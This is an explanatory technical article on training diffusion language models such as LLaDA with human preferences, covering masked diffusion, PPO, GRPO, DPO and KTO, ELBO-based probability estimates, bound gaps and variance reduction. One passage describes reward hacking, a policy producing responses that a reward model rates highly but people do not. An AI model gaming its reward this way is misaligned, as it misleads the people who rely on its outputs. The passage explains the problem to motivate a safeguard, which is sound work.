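# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for diffusion language models: methods, memory cost, stability and reward hacking

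## Diffusion language models and training on human preferences

A diffusion language model writes text by starting from a response made up entirely of masks or random tokens (words or pieces of words) and filling it in over several steps. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right and choose each token based on the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which responses are better. It was developed on autoregressive models, and its standard methods all use the probability that the model gives to a complete response. An autoregressive model can compute this probability in one pass through the network. For a diffusion language model, computing it exactly is infeasible for any response of ordinary length, and much of the research on RLHF for these models deals with the consequences.

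The main reason to use diffusion language models is speed. An autoregressive model runs once for every token it writes, while the time a diffusion model takes depends on the number of filling-in steps rather than the length of the text (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues' tutorial *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, finishes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes on average (DiffusionGemma Team, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026).

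### How masked diffusion works

Diffusion models first succeeded with images, where a network learns to remove random noise from a picture. Words have no obvious equivalent of a slightly noisy pixel, so most open-source diffusion language models use masks as their noise. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most studied of these models, LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters.

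Training starts from a finished text. The trainer draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t, independently of the others. A Transformer network, the denoiser, receives the partly masked text and outputs, for every masked position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training then minimises

L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, z) ]

where y is the original text, z its masked version, x the prompt (absent in the first phase of training), and the sum runs over the masked positions only. E stands for the average over texts, masking rates and random maskings. The factor 1/t makes up for the number of hidden tokens: at t = 0.1 only about a tenth of the positions contribute to the sum, and multiplying by ten brings it back to the scale of the whole text.

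BERT, a 2018 language model, was also trained to predict hidden tokens, but the share it hid was fixed. LLaDA varies the share over the whole range because generation begins with every token hidden and ends with almost all of them visible. LLaDA was trained this way on 2.3 trillion tokens of general text and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. In the second phase, only tokens in the response were masked.

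To generate a response, the developer fixes a length and a number of steps. Every response position starts out masked. At each step the denoiser predicts all the masked positions at once, and the sampler (the procedure that decides what to keep) puts some of those predictions back under masks. In moving from masking rate t to a lower rate s, it remasks a fraction s/t of them. Take the prompt "Where did Anna leave her keys?", a response of eight tokens including the full stop, and four steps, so that the masking rate falls from 1 to 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. An invented but typical run goes like this:

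| Step | Positions predicted | Predictions remasked | Response after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | She □ □ □ □ □ □ . |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | She left them □ □ □ □ . |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | She left them on the □ □ . |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | She left them on the kitchen table . |

In the last step, the sampler can produce two words that don't fit together, because it draws each one from the denoiser's probabilities without regard to the other. If "kitchen table", "kitchen counter" and "coffee table" are all plausible, it can produce "coffee counter". With eight steps instead of four, the sampler could avoid this by revealing one token at a time, but generation would take twice as long.

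LLaDA uses low-confidence remasking, which keeps the denoiser's highest-probability predictions and remasks the rest. That is why "She" and the full stop come first in the example. In principle the sampler should choose at random which predictions to remask, since training hid tokens at random, but *MDPO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning LLaDA, reports that low-confidence remasking clearly beats random remasking on downstream tasks.

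LLaDA never changes a token once it has kept it, so early mistakes stay in the text. *MDPO* proposes tracking the highest confidence each position has reached so far, so that the sampler can mask earlier choices again. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and larger model from Ant Group and university partners that overwrites tokens directly. The model fills a masked position when the most probable token's probability passes one threshold, and replaces a visible token when a different token's probability passes another. Lowering the threshold for filling speeds up generation but leaves more errors to repair. The 100-billion-parameter version averages 72.3 on the paper's benchmarks at 5.9 tokens per pass in its fast mode, and 73.5 at 3.6 tokens per pass in its careful mode.

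For long responses, diffusion language models also use block-wise decoding. The sampler divides the response into blocks and finishes them from left to right, but the tokens within each block may appear in any order. The response can grow until an end marker appears, so nobody has to guess its length beforehand. Blocks also save computation. In the original LLaDA, every position attends to every other, so each newly revealed token changes the network's internal results at every position, and the model has to recompute them all at the next step. A block model can store and reuse the results for finished blocks. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, the LLaDA family uses blocks of 32 tokens, NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion uses blocks of 16, and DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256.

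DiffusionGemma also uses a different kind of noise from the others, starting each block from random words instead of masks. This variant is known as uniform-state diffusion. The model can revise any token in the current block until the block is finished. Masked models typically train faster and predict text better, while uniform-state models correct themselves more easily and so tolerate faster sampling. Continuous diffusion models add noise to the numerical vectors that represent tokens. They nearly vanished from research after 2023 and are returning in 2026, as Dieleman recounts in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026).

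### How training on preferences works

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already learned from example responses, as LLaDA did in its second training phase. The developer makes two copies of this model, a policy that is trained and a reference model π_ref that stays frozen. We can treat the policy as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x.

Annotators then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a network r(x, y) that outputs a score for any response. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it is

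−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. A gap of 2 points between two responses amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time; a gap of zero means even odds. Only gaps matter. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

The policy should now produce responses that score well, but within limits. The reward model has learned from a finite set of comparisons, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything in that set. A policy that chases the score without restraint can end up with responses that the reward model rates highly and people do not, which is one form of reward hacking. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

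maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

with both averages taken over the policy's own responses. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the constant β sets the price of drift.

Four methods for pursuing this goal, or a similar one, recur in work on diffusion models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard forms of the first three.

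Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns by trial. The policy generates rollouts, which are responses produced during training so that the reward model can score them. A second network, the value network, estimates what score to expect, and the advantage A measures how far the actual result exceeds the expectation. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

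Here the probability ratio ρ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Training should push ρ above 1 for good responses and below 1 for bad ones. The clip function limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a good response is 1.2 times as probable as it was, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This keeps one batch of rollouts from changing the policy too much. For autoregressive models, trainers commonly compute the ratio token by token.

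Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network, which is often about as large as the policy itself. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt and grades them against each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. These advantages go into PPO's clipped expression, usually with the KL penalty subtracted.

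Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither rollouts nor a separate reward model. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about the penalised objective above: the policy that maximises it has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it involves a sum over all possible responses. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy, and in the gap between two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

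−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The quantity inside σ is the preference score. It measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does, scaled by β. Minimising the loss raises this score, and the procedure resembles ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of pairs.

Pairs are not always to be had. A thumbs-up button, for instance, produces single responses with a verdict attached. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, works with data of this kind. Write h for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the amount by which the policy has raised the log-probability of a response, and z for an estimate of the policy's average drift from the reference model. Apart from weights for the two kinds of verdict, the loss is

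1 − σ( β(h − z) ) for a good response, and 1 − σ( β(z − h) ) for a bad one

so that training pushes good responses above the average drift and bad ones below it. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses suggested the shape of the curve.

### The missing log-probability

All of these formulas contain log π(y | x). DPO needs four such values per comparison, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. KTO needs two per labelled response, plus those used to compute z. In PPO and GRPO, the probability ratio is the exponential of a difference between two log-probabilities, and the KL penalty also uses log-probabilities.

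For an autoregressive model this is no obstacle. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The trainer feeds the finished response through the network once, reads off one term per token and adds them up.

Now take the three-token response "Cats drink milk" from a masked diffusion model that reveals one token at a time in random order. It could have come about from left to right, with probability

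p(Cats | □ □ □) · p(drink | Cats □ □) · p(milk | Cats drink □)

or from right to left, with probability

p(milk | □ □ □) · p(drink | □ □ milk) · p(Cats | □ drink milk)

or in any of four other orders, 3! = 6 in all. The probability of the response is the average of the six products. If the denoiser's predictions agreed perfectly with one another, the products would all be equal and any one of them would do. A trained network offers no such guarantee.

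For a three-token response, the six orders pass through only seven different masked states, so computing every factor takes only seven runs of the denoiser. The number of states roughly doubles with each additional token, and a 100-token response has about 10³⁰ of them. Revealing several tokens in one step adds more routes to the same text. With low-confidence remasking, the order depends on the denoiser's own predictions, so an average over random orders no longer describes the distribution that the responses come from.

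Earlier work on language models offers a partial solution. XLNet, which Li, Chen and colleagues discuss in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025), also learned to predict tokens in every possible order. Its training objective was the average of the log-probabilities over all orders, and a few randomly drawn orders give an unbiased estimate of that average. RLHF instead requires the logarithm of the average probability, which is at least as large and which a few random draws estimate with bias. Trainers of diffusion models usually substitute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which also lies at or below the true value, and estimate it from randomly masked versions of the response.

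### The models in late 2026, and what is known of their training

Nie and colleagues trained the original LLaDA without reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on example responses, it performed slightly worse than the instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which they attributed to the lack of reinforcement learning. Other papers soon began to address this, including *LLaDA 1.5* (2025), which trained the model on preferences. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) then scaled the family to 100 billion parameters.

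LLaDA2.1 followed in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Its developers describe its reinforcement learning stage as the first large-scale one for diffusion language models. They use PPO's clipped objective, but replace the log-probability, which they cannot compute, with an evidence lower bound (ELBO). They do not specify what the model was rewarded for, so it is unclear how much of the training, if any, relied on human judgements.

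DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google DeepMind built it from an autoregressive model, Gemma 4, and some ability was lost in the conversion. It scores 69.1 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 88.3 for Gemma 4. But it is faster, writing 1,479 tokens a second on a single H100 chip, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with its own acceleration switched on. Its last training stage combines reinforcement learning with training to use fewer steps. For this stage, the DiffusionGemma Team adapted the data mix from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning, aiming at helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Developers normally use a reward model trained on preferences for goals like helpfulness, but in describing this stage the team gives neither the formula for the combined objective nor the source of the rewards.

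The most capable commercial line is Inception's Mercury. Mercury 3, released on October 19, 2026, is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. On Inception's benchmarks it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster, as Constantin reported in *Inception's Mercury 3* (2026). Inception's launch announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, gives its speed as 1,068 tokens a second. Both rivals are fast, low-priced models, and no diffusion model has yet had the compute and data of the largest autoregressive ones. Inception has said little about human feedback. For the preceding release, it used customer feedback and failures in live use to improve its tests and focus training, according to its *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. This could mean preference training as described above or only a better choice of examples.

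Published research on RLHF for diffusion language models therefore relies heavily on the open models. Kuleshov and colleagues call LLaDA the default target for work on post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. LLaDA's 8-billion-parameter version is small by 2026 standards, and results from it may not hold for a model the size of Mercury 3 or for one that uses no masks, such as DiffusionGemma.

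## Estimating the probability of a response

Trainers of diffusion language models use three substitutes for log π(y | x). The most common is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which usually takes several passes through the denoiser. Another takes only one pass, with the whole response hidden. The third, which takes more computation than the ELBO, is the probability of the specific steps that produced the response. The three can differ widely even when the response has only two tokens.

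Take the prompt "Where was she born?" and the response "New York", from a model that reveals one token at a time in random order. Suppose the denoiser makes these predictions:

| Visible so far | Probability of "New" in first position | Probability of "York" in second position |
|---|---|---|
| □ □ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New □ | – | 0.5 |
| □ York | 0.8 | – |

The model produces "New York" with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 when it fills in the words from left to right, and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 when it fills them in from right to left. Each order comes up half the time, so the overall probability is 0.14. A substitute should reproduce the natural logarithm of this probability, which is about −1.97.

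### The evidence lower bound

The ELBO of a response is the training objective of a masked diffusion model, with the sign reversed and applied to that response alone:

ELBO(y | x) = E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, z) ] ≤ log π(y | x)

As in training, t is a random masking rate, z is the partly masked response, and the sum covers only the masked positions. The weight 1/t compensates for the positions left out. The prompt x stays visible, and E now averages over masking rates and maskings of this one response.

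Computing the full average would mean running the denoiser on every possible masking, so trainers draw n masked samples and average those:

ELBO estimate = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1/tⱼ) · Σ log p(yᵢ | x, zⱼ)

Each masked sample requires one forward pass. The estimate is unbiased (it equals the ELBO on average), and its variance is proportional to 1/n for n samples, as *LLaDA 1.5* proves. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many passes.

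Individual samples vary a great deal. At a masking rate of t = 0.05, about nine in ten masked samples of a two-token response hide no tokens and contribute zero, while the weight 1/t multiplies the rest by twenty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) gives an equivalent formula with lower variance. The trainer draws the number of hidden tokens l uniformly from 1 to the response length L, hides exactly l tokens, and replaces the weight 1/t with L/l. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this estimator.

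For "New York" it allows only three masked samples:

| Hidden | How often | Value of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | 1/2 | log 0.4 + log 0.1 = −3.22 |
| "York" | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39 |
| "New" | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.8 = −0.45 |

The average, weighted by how often each value occurs, is −2.07. The standard deviation of a single sample is 1.20. Averaging eight samples reduces it to 0.42, and averaging 128 reduces it to 0.11.

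Published choices of n cover this whole range. LLaDA's developers used 128 samples to estimate log-probabilities. *LLaDA 1.5*, which also reduces noise without adding samples, uses eight by default. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *GDSD* that reinforcement learning still works with about four.

### The gap in the bound

The estimate for "New York" converges to −2.07 instead of the correct −1.97, however many samples the trainer draws, because the ELBO averages logarithms. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ELBO equals the log-probability of the response along each filling order, averaged over all possible orders. The proof counts the orders in which the sampler reaches a given partly filled state and fills a given position next. Random masking weights the prediction of that position from that state by exactly the share of all orders that do this.

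In the example, the average of the logs is

(log 0.20 + log 0.08) / 2 = (−1.61 − 2.53) / 2 = −2.07

whereas the log of the average is

log( (0.20 + 0.08) / 2 ) = log 0.14 = −1.97

The difference of 0.10 is the gap in the bound. It cannot be negative, because the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). It is zero only if every order gives the response the same probability. When the probabilities differ only a little between orders, the gap is about half the variance of the log-probability across orders.

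An ELBO estimate therefore contains two separate errors. The first is noise from sampling only some of the possible maskings, which more samples reduce. The second is a gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability, which exists because the denoiser's predictions along one order disagree with its predictions along another. A million masked samples would give an estimate very close to −2.07, but this would still be 0.10 too low, and only changing the denoiser can close the gap.

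The gap exactly equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions over filling orders (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, *DiPOD*, 2026). The first is the distribution that the ELBO assumes, in which all orders are equally likely. The second is the distribution of orders that the model actually follows when it produces this response. When the model writes "New York", it has filled in the words from left to right in 0.20/0.28, or 71 per cent, of cases. The divergence of 50/50 from 71/29 is 0.10, the same as the gap above.

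*SPG* (2025) also estimates the log-probability from above. If a token has probability a in one context and b in another, the ELBO contributes ½(log a + log b), which responds most to changes in the smaller probability. The estimate in *SPG* contributes (1/k) · log( (aᵏ + bᵏ)/2 ), with k at least 1, which responds most to the larger. This is useful for responses that training should make less likely, since the aim is to lower their probability in contexts where it is still high. A true upper bound is as hard to compute as the probability itself, so *SPG* uses an approximation. Estimates of it from a few masked samples are biased because the logarithm is taken after averaging.

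### One pass with the whole response hidden

In online reinforcement learning the trainer has to score many fresh rollouts, and even a few passes for each one add up. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, therefore use only one. They hide every token of the response, run the denoiser once and add up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens:

log π(y | x) ≈ Σ log p(yᵢ | x′, □ □ … □)

Here x′ is the prompt with some of its tokens masked too, each with a fixed probability. The trainer usually makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts, and Zhao and colleagues draw a new prompt mask for each update. This variation acts as regularisation, so the trainer can make more updates before generating new responses. Within one update, the current policy, the old policy and the reference model all receive the same masked prompt.

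With the prompt fully visible, the estimate for "New York" is log 0.4 + log 0.1 = −3.22, a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.14. The same number appears in the table of masked samples above because a one-pass estimate uses only the ELBO's most heavily masked sample. The only noise in this estimate comes from masking the prompt, but its systematic error is large.

The error comes from treating the tokens as independent. The denoiser predicts "York" without knowing that the first word is "New". Better training does not cure this. Suppose a sentence can end only in "kitchen table", "kitchen counter" or "coffee table", each with probability 1/3, and the denoiser has learned this perfectly. With both words hidden, it correctly gives "kitchen" and "table" a probability of 2/3 each, and "coffee" and "counter" 1/3 each. The one-pass estimates are the products of these:

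| Ending | True probability | One-pass estimate |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen table | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| kitchen counter | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| coffee table | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| coffee counter | 0 | 1/9 |

With a perfect denoiser, the ELBO would be exact for all three real endings, because both orders would give the same probability. The one-pass estimate is too high for some endings and too low for others, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Zhao and colleagues still used it to improve LLaDA's results in mathematics and puzzles, but Tang and colleagues note that it has since done worse than ELBO-based methods.

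### The probability of the denoising path

A rollout leaves a record of the partly masked states that the response passed through. This sequence is the denoising path, and its probability is a product over steps. In logarithms it is

log P(path | x) = Σₖ [ log m(Sₖ | zₖ) + Σ log p(yᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

where zₖ is the state before step k and Sₖ is the set of positions that the sampler reveals in that step. The term m(Sₖ | zₖ) is the probability of choosing those positions, and the inner sum covers the tokens placed in them. If a step reveals several tokens, multiplying their probabilities is correct, because the sampler really does draw them independently.

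Each factor can be computed, but their product is the probability of producing the response along one path, meaning one order of filling in the tokens. When the order is random, "New York" has two paths, with probabilities ½ × 0.20 = 0.10 and ½ × 0.08 = 0.04. The probability of the response is their sum, 0.14. A long response has too many paths to add up.

This matters less for online reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the finished response, and the denoising path determines the response, so making well-rewarded paths more likely also raises the expected reward. Tang and colleagues therefore call methods based on path probabilities unbiased in principle. These methods are harder to apply to preference data, because a response written by a person or another model has no recorded denoising path.

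Ordinary path formulas also leave out m. *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* (Singh and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a sampler that draws positions at random, with higher probability where the denoiser is more confident. The loss uses only the probabilities of the tokens given those positions, so for "New York" it would use 0.20 or 0.08 instead of 0.10 or 0.04.

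Omitting the factor m is harmless if the sampler chooses positions without regard to the denoiser, because m is then the same under the current and old policies and cancels in the probability ratio. But when the choice depends on confidence, each update to the denoiser also changes which positions tend to be revealed first, and a formula without m doesn't account for this change. In Singh and Belilovsky's method, the policy learns the order only indirectly, through its confidence in the tokens. They name two other methods, LLaDOU and MAPG, that train the choice of positions as well. LLaDOU adds a component to the network that predicts which positions to reveal.

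The path probability equals the response probability when a model chooses positions by a fixed rule, such as always revealing the position where the denoiser is most confident. Most large masked models work this way. For a given response, such a rule allows only one order, so the sum over paths has a single nonzero term. Turok and colleagues use this to compute exact probabilities for existing models without retraining them. Their procedure replays generation. It applies the rule to find the next positions, adds the log-probabilities of the correct tokens there, reveals those tokens and repeats. It needs no recorded path, so it also works for text the model did not generate. If the denoiser in the example is more confident about the first position at the start, the probability of "New York" is exactly 0.20.

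The exact value holds only for the denoiser and ordering rule used to compute it. After an update, the same rule may pick a different order for the same response, so the trainer has to replay generation for each model separately. The method also doesn't cover samplers that choose positions at random or revise tokens they have already placed, as LLaDA2.1 does.

The main drawback of exact replay is the compute it requires, since each step needs its own forward pass. He, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) that a typical reasoning response takes about 256 steps, and therefore 256 passes. An ELBO estimate with 128 samples takes more compute than exact replay for a short answer, but one with four or eight samples takes far less for a long response.

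| Estimate | Value for "New York" (correct: −1.97) | Forward passes | Noise | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −2.07 on average | n, often 4 to 128 | Variance falls as 1/n | Too low unless all orders agree |
| One pass | −3.22 | 1 | Only from masking the prompt | Too high or too low; ignores links between response tokens |
| Path, tokens only | −1.61 or −2.53 | One per step | None for a given path | Covers one path and omits the choice of positions |

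### How large the gap is in trained models

The case for using the ELBO depends on the gap between it and the true log-likelihood being small. *LLaDA 1.5* calls this gap negligible for a well-trained model whose steps are infinitely small, citing earlier research on diffusion models. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* describes the bound as tight, citing its success in evaluation and preference training.

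Small steps ensure that the model reveals one token at a time, but the model in the "New York" example already does that and still has a gap. The claim therefore depends on the model being "well-trained". With perfect training the gap would be zero, so the claim's accuracy depends on how close a real model comes to perfect training and whether it stays that close once preference training begins.

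Turok and colleagues provide evidence on the first point. They scored LLaDA on ordinary text, once with the ELBO and once with an exact replay that revealed the most confident position first, within blocks of 32 tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability, fell from 15.29 with the ELBO to 14.50 with the exact replay on Wikipedia text, from 39.04 to 36.00 on passages from novels and from 85.17 to 78.91 on news. These are differences of 0.05 to 0.08 in log-probability per token. Over 100 tokens, even the smallest would make the ELBO understate the probability of the text by a factor of about 200.

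Only part of this difference is the gap in the bound. The rest arises because the ELBO assumes a model that fills positions in random order, while the exact figure is for a model that fills the most confident positions first. If "New York" were always generated from left to right, its log-probability would be −1.61 and the ELBO would be 0.46 too low. The gap in the bound would account for 0.10 of that error, and assuming the wrong order would account for the other 0.36. Trainers who use the ELBO with a confidence-based sampler face both errors, so the combined figure is still relevant to them.

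Turok and colleagues' results on multiple-choice tests suggest that the error varies between responses. This matters because preference training compares responses, so a constant error would cancel out. LLaDA answers these tests by picking the option with the highest estimated probability. Across six tests, it averaged 54.3 per cent correct with a 128-sample ELBO and 56.8 per cent with exact probabilities under the confidence rule. If the two estimates had differed by the same amount for every option, LLaDA would have chosen the same answers. However, some of the improvement may arise because the confidence rule defines a better model for answering questions.

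Direct preference optimisation has some further protection against the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, because it subtracts the reference model's ELBO from the policy's for the same response. *LLaDA 1.5* argues that the structure of the loss helps reduce the gap's effect. The two models are identical at the start of training, so their gaps cancel completely. After that, only the difference between their gaps affects the loss.

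But the gap can change during training, which can make the ELBO misleading. Suppose training moves the two order probabilities for "New York" from 0.20 and 0.08 to 0.30 and 0.02. The probability of the response rises from 0.14 to 0.16, but its ELBO falls from −2.07 to −2.56. If the aim was to discourage this response, the training objective would improve even though the response had become more likely.

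Tang and colleagues call the gap non-negligible and cite Jiang and colleagues, who argue that this kind of drift occurs during reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues accept that the ELBO is a good approximation near a well-trained starting point, but argue that nothing in the reward keeps the gap small afterwards. They trained a toy model that writes two tokens, each either A or B, in random order, so that they could compute the exact probability throughout. When they used the ELBO in place of the log-probability, the gap grew substantially. With the *SPG* method, which uses the upper estimate for poorly rewarded responses, the gap grew less but was still considerable.

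Jiang and colleagues' evidence for LLaDA is indirect. Adding a term that keeps the bound tight made training more stable and improved the results, as one would expect if a growing gap had been harming training. Neither they nor Turok and colleagues isolate the gap's effect in a full-sized model. The claim in *LLaDA 1.5* is therefore reasonable early in preference training, when the policy is still close to its reference model, but it may not hold over a long run of online reinforcement learning.

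## Learning from preferred and rejected responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually keeps the policy close to its reference model, so noise in the ELBO estimates is a bigger problem than the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. Each estimate is rough when it uses only a few masked samples per response, and DPO combines four of these estimates.

### DPO with four ELBOs

*LLaDA 1.5*, whose final version appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, replaces the four log-probabilities in DPO's preference score with ELBOs. Let B(y) be the ELBO of response y under the policy and B_ref(y) its ELBO under the reference model. The preference score is then

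s = β · [ B(y⁺) − B_ref(y⁺) ] − β · [ B(y⁻) − B_ref(y⁻) ]

and the loss is −log σ(s), as in ordinary DPO. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every pair begins with s = 0 and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

With n masked samples per response, estimating the score of a pair takes 4n forward passes. The trainer uses the estimate ŝ to change the policy in the direction

β · σ(−ŝ) · [ gradient of B(y⁺) − gradient of B(y⁻) ]

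where the estimates of B(y⁺) and B(y⁻) supply the two gradients. The part in brackets makes the policy better at filling in the preferred response and worse at filling in the rejected one. The factor σ(−ŝ) sets how much the pair counts. It is near 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

### Why a correct score gives a biased loss

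Each ELBO estimate is unbiased, and ŝ only adds and subtracts these estimates, so ŝ equals s on average. But the loss computed from ŝ is too high on average because −log σ is convex. Underestimating s raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, if the true score of a pair is 0 and the estimate is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the loss is 0.13 or 2.13, which averages 1.13 instead of the correct 0.69.

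The bias also affects the update. Suppose the policy has already learned a pair well, with a true score of 4. The pair's weight in the update should then be σ(−4) = 0.018. If noise makes the estimated score 0 half the time and 8 the other half, the average weight is 0.25, about fourteen times too large. With still larger errors, the weight is almost always close to 0 or 1, depending mostly on the random masking.

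The earlier version of *LLaDA 1.5* shows that averaging over a batch of m pairs divides the variance of the loss by m but leaves the bias unchanged. Reducing the noise in ŝ reduces both. The slope of log σ is never steeper than 1, so an error in the score cannot cause a larger error in the loss. The average size of the error in a pair's loss is therefore at most the standard deviation of ŝ, and the variance of the loss is at most four times the variance of ŝ. Similar bounds hold for the gradient, but they also depend on the noise in the gradient of ŝ.

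### Three ways to reduce the noise

*LLaDA 1.5* combines three techniques under the name variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO). None of them introduces bias into ŝ.

The simplest method is to draw more masked samples. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of samples, n, and so does memory if the trainer processes all the samples together.

VRPO also uses a new masking rate for every masked sample. (The paper calls masking rates timesteps.) A trainer with four samples to spend could instead draw one rate and mask the response four times at that rate. The variance of the estimate is

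V_rate / (number of rates) + V_mask / n

where V_rate comes from the choice of masking rate and V_mask from the choice of tokens to hide at a given rate. Using more rates reduces the first term at no extra cost, so the best choice is n rates with one masked sample each.

For the response "New York" from the previous section, the estimator first draws the number of hidden tokens, which serves as the masking rate, and then chooses which tokens to hide. V_rate is 1.33 and V_mask is only 0.11. Four samples with separately drawn numbers of hidden tokens have a standard deviation of 0.60. Four samples that all hide the same number have a standard deviation of 1.16, slightly below the 1.20 of a single sample.

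The third technique gives the policy and the reference model the same masked samples of each response. The preference score depends on the difference between their ELBOs, and the variance of a difference is

Var(B̂ − B̂_ref) = Var(B̂) + Var(B̂_ref) − 2 · Cov(B̂, B̂_ref)

where B̂ and B̂_ref are the two estimates. With separate masks the covariance is zero, and the two variances simply add up. With shared masks, a masked sample that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other too, and most of the noise cancels.

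Suppose training has raised all four of the denoiser's probabilities for "New York" by 10%, for example from 0.4 to 0.44 and from 0.1 to 0.11. The ELBO has then risen by 2 · log 1.1 = 0.19. If both models use the same masked sample, the difference between their estimates is exactly 0.19, whichever tokens are masked. If each model uses its own masked sample, the difference still averages 0.19, but its standard deviation is 1.7, about nine times the change being measured. Real training changes some predictions more than others, so some noise remains even with shared masks.

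*LLaDA 1.5* uses the same masks for the current model and the reference model. It calls this antithetic sampling, but statisticians usually call it common random numbers and use "antithetic sampling" for a different method. Online reinforcement learning methods have also adopted it. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* combines it with complementary masks, in which a second masked sample hides exactly the tokens that the first left visible. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also shares masks between the two models.

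Sharing masks works only while the two models still respond to masks in similar ways. As a check on this, LLaDA 1.5 reports the correlation between the two models' ELBO estimates for 128 examples, which fell from 0.99998 early in training to 0.99915 at the end. These figures somewhat overstate the similarity because the correlation is across different responses, and a long response has a low ELBO under both models whichever masks the trainer uses.

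### LLaDA 1.5

To test VRPO, the researchers trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs. About 35 per cent of the pairs were creative writing, 18 per cent general knowledge questions, 16 per cent language-processing tasks, 14 per cent mathematics and 5 per cent code. They made one pass through the pairs with β = 0.2 and n = 8, and added a small amount of ordinary supervised loss for stability. Training took about 405 GPU-hours on H100 chips, or roughly two days on a machine with eight of them, which is less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used to pretrain LLaDA. The researchers did not search for better settings because they lacked the hardware.

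They compared the result with the original LLaDA and with naive DPO, which uses a single masked sample and separate masks for the two models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaDA | Naive DPO | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 42.2 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
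| MBPP | Programming | 41.0 | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests, AI judge | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
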